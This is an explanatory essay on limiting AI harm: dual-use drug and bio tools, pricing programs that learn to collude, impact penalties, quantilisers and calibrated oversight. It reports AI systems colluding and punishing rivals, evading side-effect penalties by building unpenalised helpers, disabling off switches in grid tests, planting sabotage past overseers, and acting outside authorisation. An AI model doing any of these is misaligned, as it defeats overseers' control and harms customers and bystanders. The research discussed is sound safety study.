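A program that proposes new medicines only prints a list of molecules, and a chemist decides which to make. The program's actions are about as tightly bounded as a useful system's can be, but that doesn't limit what the chemist can do.

In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) described a thought experiment for a security conference in which they made such a program favour toxic molecules. The program normally rewarded molecules for likely medical effects and penalised them for predicted toxicity. In under six hours, the altered version proposed about 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and many new structures that it predicted to be even more toxic.

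The researchers made none of these molecules. Predicted toxicity can be wrong, and many of the candidates may be impossible to make or too unstable to use, so the number 40,000 is a poor measure of the danger. The experiment still clearly shows that a system can be misused without being faulty. The program could search for poisons because it had learned to recognise them in order to avoid them. Its designers had built that value into its objective, but it protected people only as long as users left it there.

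Tools for designing proteins and genomes raise the same problem. *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, 2025) examined 57 leading tools and placed 13 in its highest category of concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and alter them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. These figures measure the potential for misuse and the lack of protection, not how often anyone has tried to misuse a tool or how much skill and equipment an attempt would still need.

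One safeguard is to withhold knowledge from a model. The developers of Evo 2, a large open model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) reports that further training restored some of the missing ability. This is a problem for knowledge limits on open models, because the developer can't prevent further training once other people have a copy. Such limits are more useful when a company keeps the model on its own computers and controls who may change it.

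A bound can also be placed between the design and the physical world. Companies that make DNA to order commonly screen requests for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested this screening with more than 70,000 computer-designed variants of 72 proteins of concern. Existing software missed many variants. After its makers updated it, the software caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work like the originals. The exact percentage is uncertain because the researchers relied mainly on computer predictions to judge which variants would work. Screening also helps only if the supplier does it.

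A model may not be able to make these decisions itself. Großmann cites a 2026 game-theoretic result by Mattsson and colleagues showing that if an AI can't tell good users from bad ones, any advice that fully helps the good ones also helps the bad ones. A molecule generator has no information about its users, so it can never tell them apart. Großmann adds that the facts can change after the advice is given. Help with a protein interaction might be harmless today but dangerous later if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction.

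Access control is therefore the main bound against misuse, and it works best outside the model. A company can verify its customers' identities, restrict the most dangerous functions to approved laboratories, and log requests. Software can match names and sequences against a list without representing any values. Judging an unusual request from an unfamiliar laboratory does require understanding what people might want the result for, but a human reviewer can do that.

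### Pricing programs that learned to collude

Access control doesn't help when every user is entitled to the system and uses it as intended. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which two firms sold similar products and each let a program set its price. Each program could choose from only 15 prices and observe only the two prices from the previous round. Everything it learned fitted in a table of 3,375 numbers, one for each of the 15 choices it could make after each of the 225 possible pairs of prices.

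The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each number Q(s, p) in the table estimates the long-run profit from charging price p after the previous prices s. When a program tries p, it updates the number to

(1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · (π + δ · max Q(s′, p′)).

Here π is the profit the program has just earned, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is over the prices p′ it could charge next. The learning rate α sets how much one round changes the estimate, and δ, set at 0.95, determines how much future profit counts. The programs tried prices at random at first and did so less often as they learned. They couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

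In the standard version of this market, competition would lead both firms to charge about 1.47, and two firms acting as a single monopolist would charge about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain,

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly. It was usually between 70% and 90%, and averaged 85% in their main example. With three firms the average fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

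They then forced one program to cut its price. The other program cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both prices climbed back towards the old level. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which made it unprofitable. This test is important because high prices alone might have meant only that the programs had failed to learn to compete.

The market was much simpler than a real one, and the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds or more to settle. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides some real-world evidence from German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, so this evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment, but it fits the simulations well.

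Later simulations extend the result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for 300 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning needs. These models also settled above the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how far above. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simulated trading programs also earned more than competition would allow. Some learned to punish aggressive trading, as the pricing programs punished price cuts. Others shared a learning error that made them all trade too cautiously.

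These findings make it hard to find a limit on each program that would solve the problem. Hiding competitors' prices would make punishment harder, but it wouldn't correct a shared learning error. Limiting the programs to a short list of ordinary prices doesn't help either, since Calvano and colleagues had already done that. A price ceiling does limit each program, but someone has to consider the whole market to set it. In Calvano and colleagues' market, if both firms charged a ceiling price of 1.60, the profit gain would be about 43%. The regulator would need to know the firms' costs to choose the ceiling, and would have to change it when those costs changed.

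Market-level monitoring is more flexible. A regulator can compare prices with costs across a market, or require firms to submit their programs for the forced-price-cut test in a simulator. Financial exchanges already use automatic limits at this level. US stock markets, for example, pause trading when the main share index falls 7% in a day, whichever programs are selling. None of these measures requires the programs to represent fairness or customers' interests. The regulator still has to decide how high a price is too high, and existing competition law may not help much, because it mainly forbids agreements between firms and these programs never make one.

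### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Each pricing program did what its owner wanted, which was to earn as much as possible. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes more generally how a system can match its operator's intentions and still work against society's interests, because companies and markets have their own incentives, which powerful AI can amplify.

Großmann makes a stronger claim, that alignment "does not compose". If each system's alignment is supposed to show that it is safe to deploy, that must remain true when it interacts with other aligned systems. If a group of them needs a separate guarantee, the guarantees for the individual systems don't extend to the group. The same problem arises when the group deals with people and institutions.

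He cites several experiments in support. Shen and colleagues (2026) built organisations of agents from models trained to follow the written principles of the AI company Anthropic. The organisations met business goals better than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues (2026) found that pressure to conform could lead a population of agents to adopt the opposite of the position each would take alone. Nakamura and colleagues (2026) gave agents a common goal and a private channel. Some began to pursue conflicting aims, though they didn't always act on their talk of collusion.

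Großmann admits that none of these studies showed that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This is a serious gap because the groups may have exposed flaws the individual agents already had. The pricing case leaves a similar doubt, because a program aligned with customers' interests as well as its owner's might not have kept prices high. The case is therefore stronger evidence against relying on alignment with an owner than against relying on shared human values.

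But shared values don't prevent every accident. Two conscientious human signallers at opposite ends of a single-track line, unable to see or contact each other, could each send a train because the line seems clear. The trains would meet head-on even though both signallers care about the passengers. Nineteenth-century railways prevented this with a token, a physical object that a driver had to carry to enter the line. Only one token was available at a time, so only one train could enter. The token represents no values, and it works equally well when the signallers are careless.

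Rules between systems can thus provide safety that the systems themselves lack. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that aligning large populations of AI agents will depend on such institutions as well as on individual models, and proposes experiments to compare different arrangements. It also warns that institutions can make a group more capable without directing it to good ends. *Full-Stack Alignment* goes further, arguing that both AI systems and institutions need to understand and respond to what people care about. That is more than the single-track line needs, because everyone agrees about the harm and one token prevents it.

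It is more plausible where nobody agrees on the number to limit. Großmann describes a 2018 study by Ensign and colleagues of programs that predict where crime will occur. Such a program may only be able to divide a fixed number of officers among neighbourhoods. But police observe more crime where there are more police, the program learns from those observations, and it sends still more officers to the same place. Ensign and colleagues showed that this loop can keep reinforcing itself even if the officers record crime accurately. A cap on each neighbourhood's share of patrols would limit this concentration, but residents who want more protection and residents who feel over-policed would choose different caps.

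## Limiting side effects and how hard the system optimises

A cap on patrols helps only if somebody knows in advance that patrols need a cap. Designers will always miss some of a system's effects, so researchers have looked for a limit that covers effects nobody listed. An impact measure is a formula for how much an action changes the world, and designers can use it to penalise large changes of every kind. A system that avoids all large changes will avoid the large bad ones too, and measuring the size of a change may require knowing much less than judging whether it is bad, which depends on everything people value.

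### Painting all the cars pink

Arbital discusses this hope in connection with task-limited AI, meaning systems that carry out human orders one at a time, where each order takes only a limited amount of effort. One of its examples is an order to paint all cars pink. The system has to find the cars and paint them, but it must not:

- paint everything else pink as well, in case some of it counts as a car
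- use white paint under pink lamps because white is cheaper
- choose a cheap paint that poisons people, or run over somebody who is standing in front of a car
- build machines that go on copying themselves after the last car is done
- build a second AI that paints cars without any of these limits.

Some of these mistakes happen because the order leaves things out, and others because the system tries too hard. Once the system has painted every car it knows about, it can raise its expected score only by becoming more certain that it hasn't missed one, and it can always do more to make sure. Arbital therefore lists low impact and mild optimisation as separate problems. A system with low impact changes little apart from the cars. A system that optimises mildly stops when the job is done well enough, and it doesn't go to absurd lengths to reduce its impact either.

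Arbital suggests that aiming for task-limited AI, instead of AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The suggestion concerns systems that could invent new technology. A paint-shop robot with one spray arm is much less worrying, though it can still break things. The early experiments on impact measures used simulated robots that were even less capable.

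### Counting the states a system can still reach

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares a robot that has to cross a room, where a vase stands on the shortest path, with one that has to make an omelette. The first can go around the vase, but the second has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette. A penalty for them can allow it and still protect the vase, because the reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, while saving a second or two does not outweigh the penalty for breaking the vase.

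A penalty of this kind needs a baseline state to compare the world with and a way to measure the difference. The simplest measure is whether the system can still get back to the baseline. This gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so a robot that has broken one gets no further penalty for breaking the rest.

Relative reachability asks instead how many states the system can no longer get to. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the system can get from state x to state y and 0 if it can't. (The full version also gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) If b is the baseline and c is the current state, the penalty is

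the average of max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0) over all states s.

A room where the only things that can change are three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states. The robot can reach all eight while the vases are intact. After it breaks one, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking a third raises it to 0.875. The penalty now grows with the damage, but not in proportion. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first would add slightly more to the penalty than breaking the other 99 together, because the formula counts states rather than vases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care most about being able to reach, and learning those weights from people.

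One test of the measures used a small grid where a learner had to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could get it out. With the simplest measure, the learner always took that route. With relative reachability, it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact by what the system could still achieve. They call the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Its penalty for taking action a in state s is

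the sum of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no action)| over all auxiliary goals i.

The parts mean:

- An auxiliary goal is an extra goal that designers supply only for this measurement. The system doesn't pursue it.
- Q_i(s, a) is how well the system could do at goal i from now on, if it took action a first and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The pricing programs kept estimates of the same kind, with profit as the goal.
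- "No action" means doing nothing for one step.
- The vertical bars turn every difference into a positive number, so gains in ability count as well as losses.

Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of Q_i(s, no action), so that the units of the auxiliary goals don't matter. They multiply the result by a number λ, which sets how cautious the system is, and subtract it from the ordinary reward. Here is an invented example with three auxiliary goals:

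| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Walk through the vase | Walk round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase polished | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep the floor clear | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Stay near the door | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Penalty | 0 | 8 | 1 |

The "do nothing" column adds up to 20, and dividing the penalties by that total gives 0.4 and 0.05. Suppose that walking through the vase earns a reward of 1, walking round it earns 0.95 because that route is slower, and λ is 0.67. The adjusted rewards are then about 0.73 and 0.92, so the robot walks round the vase.

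In their experiments, Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, usually 30 at a time, and found that five could be enough. A robot that wrecks something or gets stuck changes how well it can achieve almost any goal, probably including the one its designers should have written. If this held outside the laboratory, a system could avoid a good deal of harm without sharing or representing human values, or having them built into its penalty.

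### What to compare the world with

The obvious baseline is the state of the world when the system started, but it can give the system a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this by simulating a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot that is only passing through lowers its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. A far more capable system with this baseline might try to stop everything within its reach from changing.

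A second possible baseline is the world as it would be if the system had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot leaves it alone. But suppose the robot's job is to save a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. It lifts the vase off and collects its reward. Because the vase would have broken without the robot, the robot then puts it back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting.

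AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The rescue costs the robot something once, and leaving the vase in safety afterwards costs nothing. To catch delayed effects, the system also has to predict what would follow from each choice. Turner and colleagues tested this version against several others on five small grids:

| The robot should not | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, compared with the start | AUP, compared with never acting | AUP, losses only | Full AUP |
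|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| push a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| bump into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| disable its off switch | fails | fails | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| put a rescued vase back on the belt | passes | fails | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| stop a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes | passes |

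A penalty on side effects has to count gains in the system's ability to achieve goals, as well as losses. A robot that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve nearly any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

Full AUP had a perfect model of each grid and looked nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test. Relative reachability did badly partly because it used a different baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it followed AUP on both points. The experiment is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for AUP's way of measuring impact, and tests on a few tiny grids can't show that either method would work in a real setting such as a street.

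Doing nothing is not always safe either. If "doing nothing" means that the junction controller leaves its switches as they are, and both are already set to turn as the trains approach, then doing nothing causes a crash and the penalty falls on the action that would prevent it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises the same difficulty for a car on a motorway. A railway can solve it by defining "no action" as turning every signal red, which engineers designed to be safe, but a moving car has no default that simple.

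People also sometimes want a system to offset its effects. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty penalises the robot for the vase when it opens the door and doesn't reduce the penalty when it closes the door, so the robot has no reason to close it. They conclude that nobody has yet found a baseline that permits good offsetting and prevents bad offsetting.

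### Whether "big" is free of human values

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls a chemical plant and is rewarded for production but penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction gives off a lot of harmless oxygen and another gives off a smaller mass of poison, so the penalty is lower for the reaction that produces poison. Changing the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help. A high value makes the system shut the plant down, and with a lower one, a kilogram of poison still counts the same as a kilogram of oxygen.

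A system that predicts more accurately has a different problem. The weather is so sensitive that a robot's movements might alter it weeks later. If every change counts, a system that could foresee this would rate all its actions as having an enormous impact, so it would do nothing. Designers can avoid this by describing the world in broader terms, as Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein recommended in a 2017 paper that Lindner and colleagues discuss. But somebody then has to decide that the description should include a hurricane but not a slightly different pattern of drizzle, which is a decision about what matters to people.

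So a useful measure of impact probably has to include some human values, though it may need far fewer than a full account of what is good. At the chemical plant, engineers could multiply the mass of each waste product by its published toxicity figure. A short table of these figures would contain the values needed, and the system wouldn't have to understand why poison is bad.

Like a shield, the measure can't cover anything missing from the system's model, such as the track worker. It can make up for something the designers left out of the objective only if the model includes it.

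### Getting round the penalty

In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong argues that a system can evade such penalties by building another one. Suppose the car-painting system builds a machine with the same order and no penalty, and then does nothing forever. The first system's penalty is zero from then on, since it is doing what the baseline assumes, while the machine paints with no penalty to restrain it. Building the machine may incur a penalty, but only once. AUP is especially vulnerable because it measures what the first system could achieve, and a helper that takes no orders from that system may barely change that.

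A penalty applied to each action separately can also fail to prevent a large effect that builds up in small steps, just as the limit on each automatic movement of the Boeing 737 MAX's stabiliser did not limit the total movement.

The robots in the grid experiments couldn't build anything, and neither can the junction controller, so Armstrong's objection matters more for systems with a wider range of actions. But a helper can also be software. An office program that can write a script and schedule it to run every night can already create one, so its designers would have to limit that ability separately.

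### Calibrating the penalty

The results depend heavily on λ. In Turner and colleagues' grids, reaching the goal ended the run, so the robot could no longer achieve any of the auxiliary goals. Its adjusted reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and the robot never finished when λ was above 1. Designers usually start with a high value and reduce it until the system does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that a single reduction may take a system straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

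Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the system is running. At each step, the system proposes several actions, one of which is a safe default. A group of overseers scores them all. An overseer can be a person, a simple rule or another AI model. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the default. The system takes the action with the highest value of its own score minus λ times the penalty, and people or software then report whether harm followed. The new λ is

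λ + η · (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 for harm and 0 for none, α is the rate of harm that people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one, which is a harm rate of 5%.

The guarantee follows from this arithmetic. Suppose that once λ reaches some level L, the penalty always outweighs the system's preferences and it takes the default, which does no harm. λ can then never rise much above L, so harm can't keep pushing it up faster than harmless actions bring it down. Starting from λ₀, the harm rate over the first T actions is at most

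α + ((L − λ₀) ÷ η + 1) ÷ T.

If L is 3 and λ₀ is 0, a 5% target guarantees no more than 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.4% after 3,000, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software faults. An AI agent wrote three repairs for each fault, and half the time the researchers secretly told it to plant a security hole in the most thorough one. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers, each with only four random project files for context. The default was the least thorough repair, which the agent never sabotaged.

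| | Sabotaged repairs accepted | Faults solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but with a 5% target it lost most of the benefit of the better repairs. It lost much less in text-based adventure games, where it limited deception, theft and other wrongs. With a 10% target in those games, violations occurred 10.9% of the time.

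Like Neth's rule of stopping when things get worse, the method suits a program that sorts post much better than one that directs trains, because it learns only from harm that has already happened. It also becomes less cautious after each period without harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method also depends on a harmless default and on overseers that react to the dangerous actions. In the games, the overseers were language models that each checked for something like honesty or fairness, so the penalty relied on values represented outside the system it restrained.

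### Helping one person at another's expense

A system can take something important from a person while having little effect on its own abilities or on which states of the world remain possible. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this using empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. Someone who can step in four directions, each leading somewhere different, has two bits of empowerment, which drops to zero if a machine holds her still.

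Yang and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a grid five squares wide, with boxes in the way. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind took the bystander into account. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less influence than she would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

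| What the assistant could do | Disempowered the bystander when increasing the user's empowerment | When inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 random layouts. Some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal, and some left her shut in a corner because freeing her didn't help the user. The most capable assistants that inferred goals kept freezing her, probably because her movements interfered with their predictions. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm, so the objective mattered as well as the ability to carry it out.

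The percentages show how often the bystander lost influence, not how much she lost. Yang and colleagues argue persuasively that relative reachability and AUP can miss such losses, although they didn't test either. AUP protects the assistant's own ability to achieve goals, which isn't reduced when somebody else is stuck in a corner. Relative reachability can register no change when the bystander can no longer achieve her goal but others can still bring it about.

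An assistant trained to increase the empowerment of both the user and the bystander left the bystander much better off, but the user earned less reward. Designers who want that result have to know that there is a bystander and decide how much each person counts.

### Quantilisers

Impact measures change what a system optimises but not how hard it optimises, so it will tend to find any gap in the measure. One wrongly scored state was enough to make a strong optimiser crash the trains. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard the system optimises. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market that doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

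A quantiliser starts from the actions an ordinary operator might take and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by its objective, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its ordinary probability. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth of ordinary behaviour and does roughly as well as someone who makes ten ordinary attempts and keeps the best.

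Let p(a) be the probability that an ordinary operator takes action a, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which can be zero but not negative. Narrowing the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. The quantiliser's expected harm is therefore at most

(1 ÷ q) · the sum of p(a) · c(a) over all actions a,

or 1/q times the harm that ordinary operators do. Nobody has to know what c is for this to be true. An action that ordinary operators never take also keeps its probability of zero, however well it scores.

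Suppose that human signallers choose aa 80% of the time, ab 10%, ba 9.9% and the crash state bb once in 1,000 choices, and that the objective wrongly scores the crash as the best state of all:

| | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signallers | 0.1% | 0.83 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.89 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

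With q = 0.1, the system crashes the trains at most once in 100 choices, although crashing them always scores highest under its objective. Its expected value is higher than the signallers' because it causes fewer delays. But this higher value mostly shows that the junction's scores are a poor guide to risk, since they count a crash as only four and a half times as bad as a delay to train 2.

At 200 such choices a day, the signallers would cause a crash every five days and the quantiliser could cause two a day, which no railway would accept. If the signallers instead caused one crash in a billion choices, the quantiliser would cause at most one in 100 million, or about one every 1,400 years. A quantiliser is acceptable when ordinary behaviour is safer than it needs to be by a factor of at least 1/q, or when the worst mistake would do little harm, as in sorting post.

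The bound also weakens over a series of choices. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual choices in a row, and operators make each one once in a hundred times. They then cause the disaster once in a million sequences. A quantiliser that narrows each choice to the top tenth can make every step ten times as likely, and so cause the disaster once in a thousand sequences. Choosing a whole plan at once keeps the limit at ten times the ordinary rate, but the system can't respond to events unless the plan already covers them.

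The method relies on people's habits being better than their written objectives. *when to use quantilization* suggests that a teacher may forget to mention some failures but shouldn't often commit them. A signaller who never thought to write "don't hit track workers" will still stop the trains when she sees a worker on the track. The quantiliser benefits from this only if its records include what she saw. If they contain only switch settings, it learns that signallers nearly always send both trains straight on, and it does the same when a worker is there.

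Ordinary behaviour also limits what a quantiliser can achieve. If only one ordinary attempt in a million would find a new medicine, q must be about a millionth for the system to be likely to find it, and the bound then allows a million times the harm of ordinary behaviour. Quantilisers are much more attractive for jobs that people already do well and would like done slightly better.

### Low impact or predicted objections

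A system could predict what people would object to and avoid that, instead of measuring impact. In the comments on Arbital's article, Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued about which approach is easier.

Yudkowsky thought, for example, that a cautious, low-impact system could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would avoid needless effects and report any large ones it expected, so that a person could check them. It would sometimes avoid harmless effects and ask about trivial ones, but he thought low impact was probably much easier to specify than the whole of human value. He didn't think it was easy, and he warned that a naive version would rearrange the entire universe to minimise "impact".

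Christiano doubted that anyone could specify "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call harm. He also proposed converting any system that is safe because it consults a person into one that consults the person only occasionally and predicts the answer the rest of the time. The new system should fail catastrophically only if it predicts wrongly or if the original would have failed too. He thought the important predictions were easy, since no competent predictor would expect him to approve a plan that killed him. The conversion would also spare people from taking part in every longer-term decision, which he expected to become impractical.

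Yudkowsky replied that a strong search might find a plan that people would approve by mistake. The system would correctly predict their approval, and the plan would kill them anyway. Christiano agreed that something might go wrong if a system searched for plans that its model of people's objections failed to catch, but he thought designers should never let it search that way.

Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round of a long project. A system that always predicts the person's most likely response will predict silence, and in any one round it has a 99% chance of being right. Over 100 rounds, the system never raises the objection, but the person would have had a 63% chance of raising it at least once.

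By the end, Yudkowsky mostly accepted the conversion as long as the predictions were accurate, not just reasonable given the data. They still disagreed about how accurate the predictions of any system worth building would be, and neither offered an experiment that could settle it.

The junction controller can't predict objections, so it can only use the low-impact approach. It hardly needs even that, because an interlocking already blocks the dangerous combinations. The disagreement matters more for a system with a narrow task, a broad model of the world and access to other people's affairs, like the agent that cancelled strangers' gym reservations. An impact penalty could easily have missed those cancellations, since each was a small change that left the agent as capable as before, even though almost anyone could have predicted that the strangers would object.

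## Whether knowing human values makes a system safer

Teaching a narrow system what people want does not necessarily make it safer, and its lack of this understanding may not be the main reason it is dangerous. An agent that predicted people's objections and acted on them would have left the gym reservations alone. But a system can predict what people want without acting on the prediction, and some predictions give it new ways to do harm.

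### Situations that no rule foresaw

Suppose a hospital's automatic drug cabinet opens only for a nurse with a prescription. If a patient's heart stops before the doctor has written one, the cabinet stays locked, even though the drug inside could save him. Anyone who understands why hospitals lock up drugs would open it. Designers can add an exception for cardiac arrest, but the next emergency may be a fire or a failed computer network. Someone who knows what the rule is for can handle all these cases without a list of exceptions.

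Designers used to have no practical way to give a machine an understanding of human values, because they would have had to write it out. The Outcome Pump in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* can't fill in anything its user forgets to mention. Language models learn from large amounts of text, including many accounts of what people want from a rescue and what they would give up for it. Some readers of the essay argue that designers can now draw on this knowledge with an ordinary sentence. One guesses that human values amount to about a gigabyte of data, and doubts that anyone would prefer to write that by hand and have to get it right the first time. Developers already use the knowledge in training, for example by having a model criticise its own answers against written principles.

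Others go further and say that today's language models can describe what users mean and mostly do it. If so, it may be easier to build a system that both understands users and obeys them than Yudkowsky's argument suggests.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger of MIRI gave the best-known reply to this hope long before such models existed. His essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* describes someone who asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and gets a terrible result. The person concludes that the machine must be too stupid to understand him, too weak to obey him, or hostile. Bensinger points out that the machine may instead understand him perfectly but give his meaning no weight, because its predictions about people are separate from its goals.

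Bensinger was answering Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who had ridiculed stories about a "dumb superintelligence". In one such story, a machine ordered to make humans happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip while they beg it not to. Loosemore thinks a machine that can't see the contradiction isn't intelligent enough to threaten anyone. To take over the world, it would have to understand many things as subtle as human happiness, including how to stop people from switching it off. He says anyone who expects it to fail completely at understanding happiness but succeed at all the others has to explain why.

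Loosemore objected that Bensinger had misread him. He said his complaint was about a machine that is absurdly incoherent in one area and brilliant everywhere else, and that he had never claimed a machine too stupid to understand "be friendly" would be too stupid to be dangerous.

Who is right depends on how the machine's goal works. If it chooses actions by interpreting the sentence "make humans happy", the dopamine drip is a gross misinterpretation, and Loosemore can fairly ask why the machine makes no other errors like it. If it instead chooses actions by a number that its designers intended to stand for happiness, there is no contradiction. It can predict the begging accurately and still use the drip, because the begging doesn't change the number.

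The railway junction shows the second case. Suppose engineers give a second table, listing the true human value of every state, to the controller that minimises recorded lateness. The controller can now predict perfectly how people would judge a crash. If its choices still depend only on lateness, it will crash the trains as often as before, about half the time under strong optimisation.

Suppose the controller adds w times the human value to its score. A perfect run and a crash have the same recorded lateness, but people value the perfect run at 0.9 and the crash at 0. If the two start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimiser with power k makes the perfect run e^(0.9·w·k) times as likely as the crash. When w is 0, they remain equally likely. When w is 0.1, the perfect run is about 2.5 times as likely at k = 10 and about 8,100 times as likely at k = 100. The controller has the same knowledge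 of human values in each case, but how much that knowledge affects its choice varies.

Bensinger also argues that designers have to write a system's goals before it is intelligent enough to help them. They might tell it to adopt human values once it understands them, but they would have to express that instruction in criteria the early system can apply. If those criteria are slightly wrong, the later system will pursue the wrong thing, even if it knows exactly what its designers regret. Language models weaken this argument because they learn much of what ordinary words mean before developers train them to follow instructions. But a model that can predict what people want won't necessarily choose it. In 2026, several capable general models acted outside their authorisation although they could describe the rules.

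Language models may still usually do what users mean, despite such failures. But the failures are evidence that a model can state a rule without following it, so anyone who argues that a system is safe has to test its behavior.

### How ignorance of people can protect them

A machine that can predict people's judgments can tell more convincing lies. Yudkowsky's "behaviorist genie" is an advanced AI that may not model minds in more detail than its designers have approved. Arbital compares it to the behaviourist psychologists of B. F. Skinner's day, who avoided discussing what went on in people's heads. The genie could understand physical objects and technology extremely well, but would find it much harder to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would also be less likely to simulate a person in enough detail that the simulation could suffer.

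Arbital admits that this is a "very severe restriction". Most other problems of building a safe AI would remain, and designers would lose some obvious ways of teaching the system what a command means, because those methods need a model of the person giving it. Designers would also need a reliable way to tell when the system was modelling a human, even indirectly, as when it models something that people partly affect, which in a city is nearly everything. They could approve each new subject by hand, but if one came up every second, they would have to make 86,400 decisions a day. Christiano commented that the idea might become relevant one day, but seemed too improbable to be worth thinking about before more urgent problems.

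The junction controller satisfies the restriction without any of this machinery. It can't manipulate a signaller because nothing in its model represents one.

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant, then researchers at DeepMind and MIRI, argue more broadly for research on advanced AI that doesn't model people. They distinguish what people actually want, after reflection, from what people approve of with limited time and information. A system that learns from human approval learns about the second, which can differ from the first.

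Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a transport network for a new city. Its owners first run it on invented cities, and its designs look good. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of its designs are good, and that inspectors approve all the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 91% of the approved designs are then good. If the system has also learned what inspectors look for, and they approve 80% of its bad designs, the figure falls to about 56%. This drop shows why Kumar and Garrabrant want an audit to be independent of what the system has learned. They compare the audit to an exam, which reveals less about a student who has studied only past papers.

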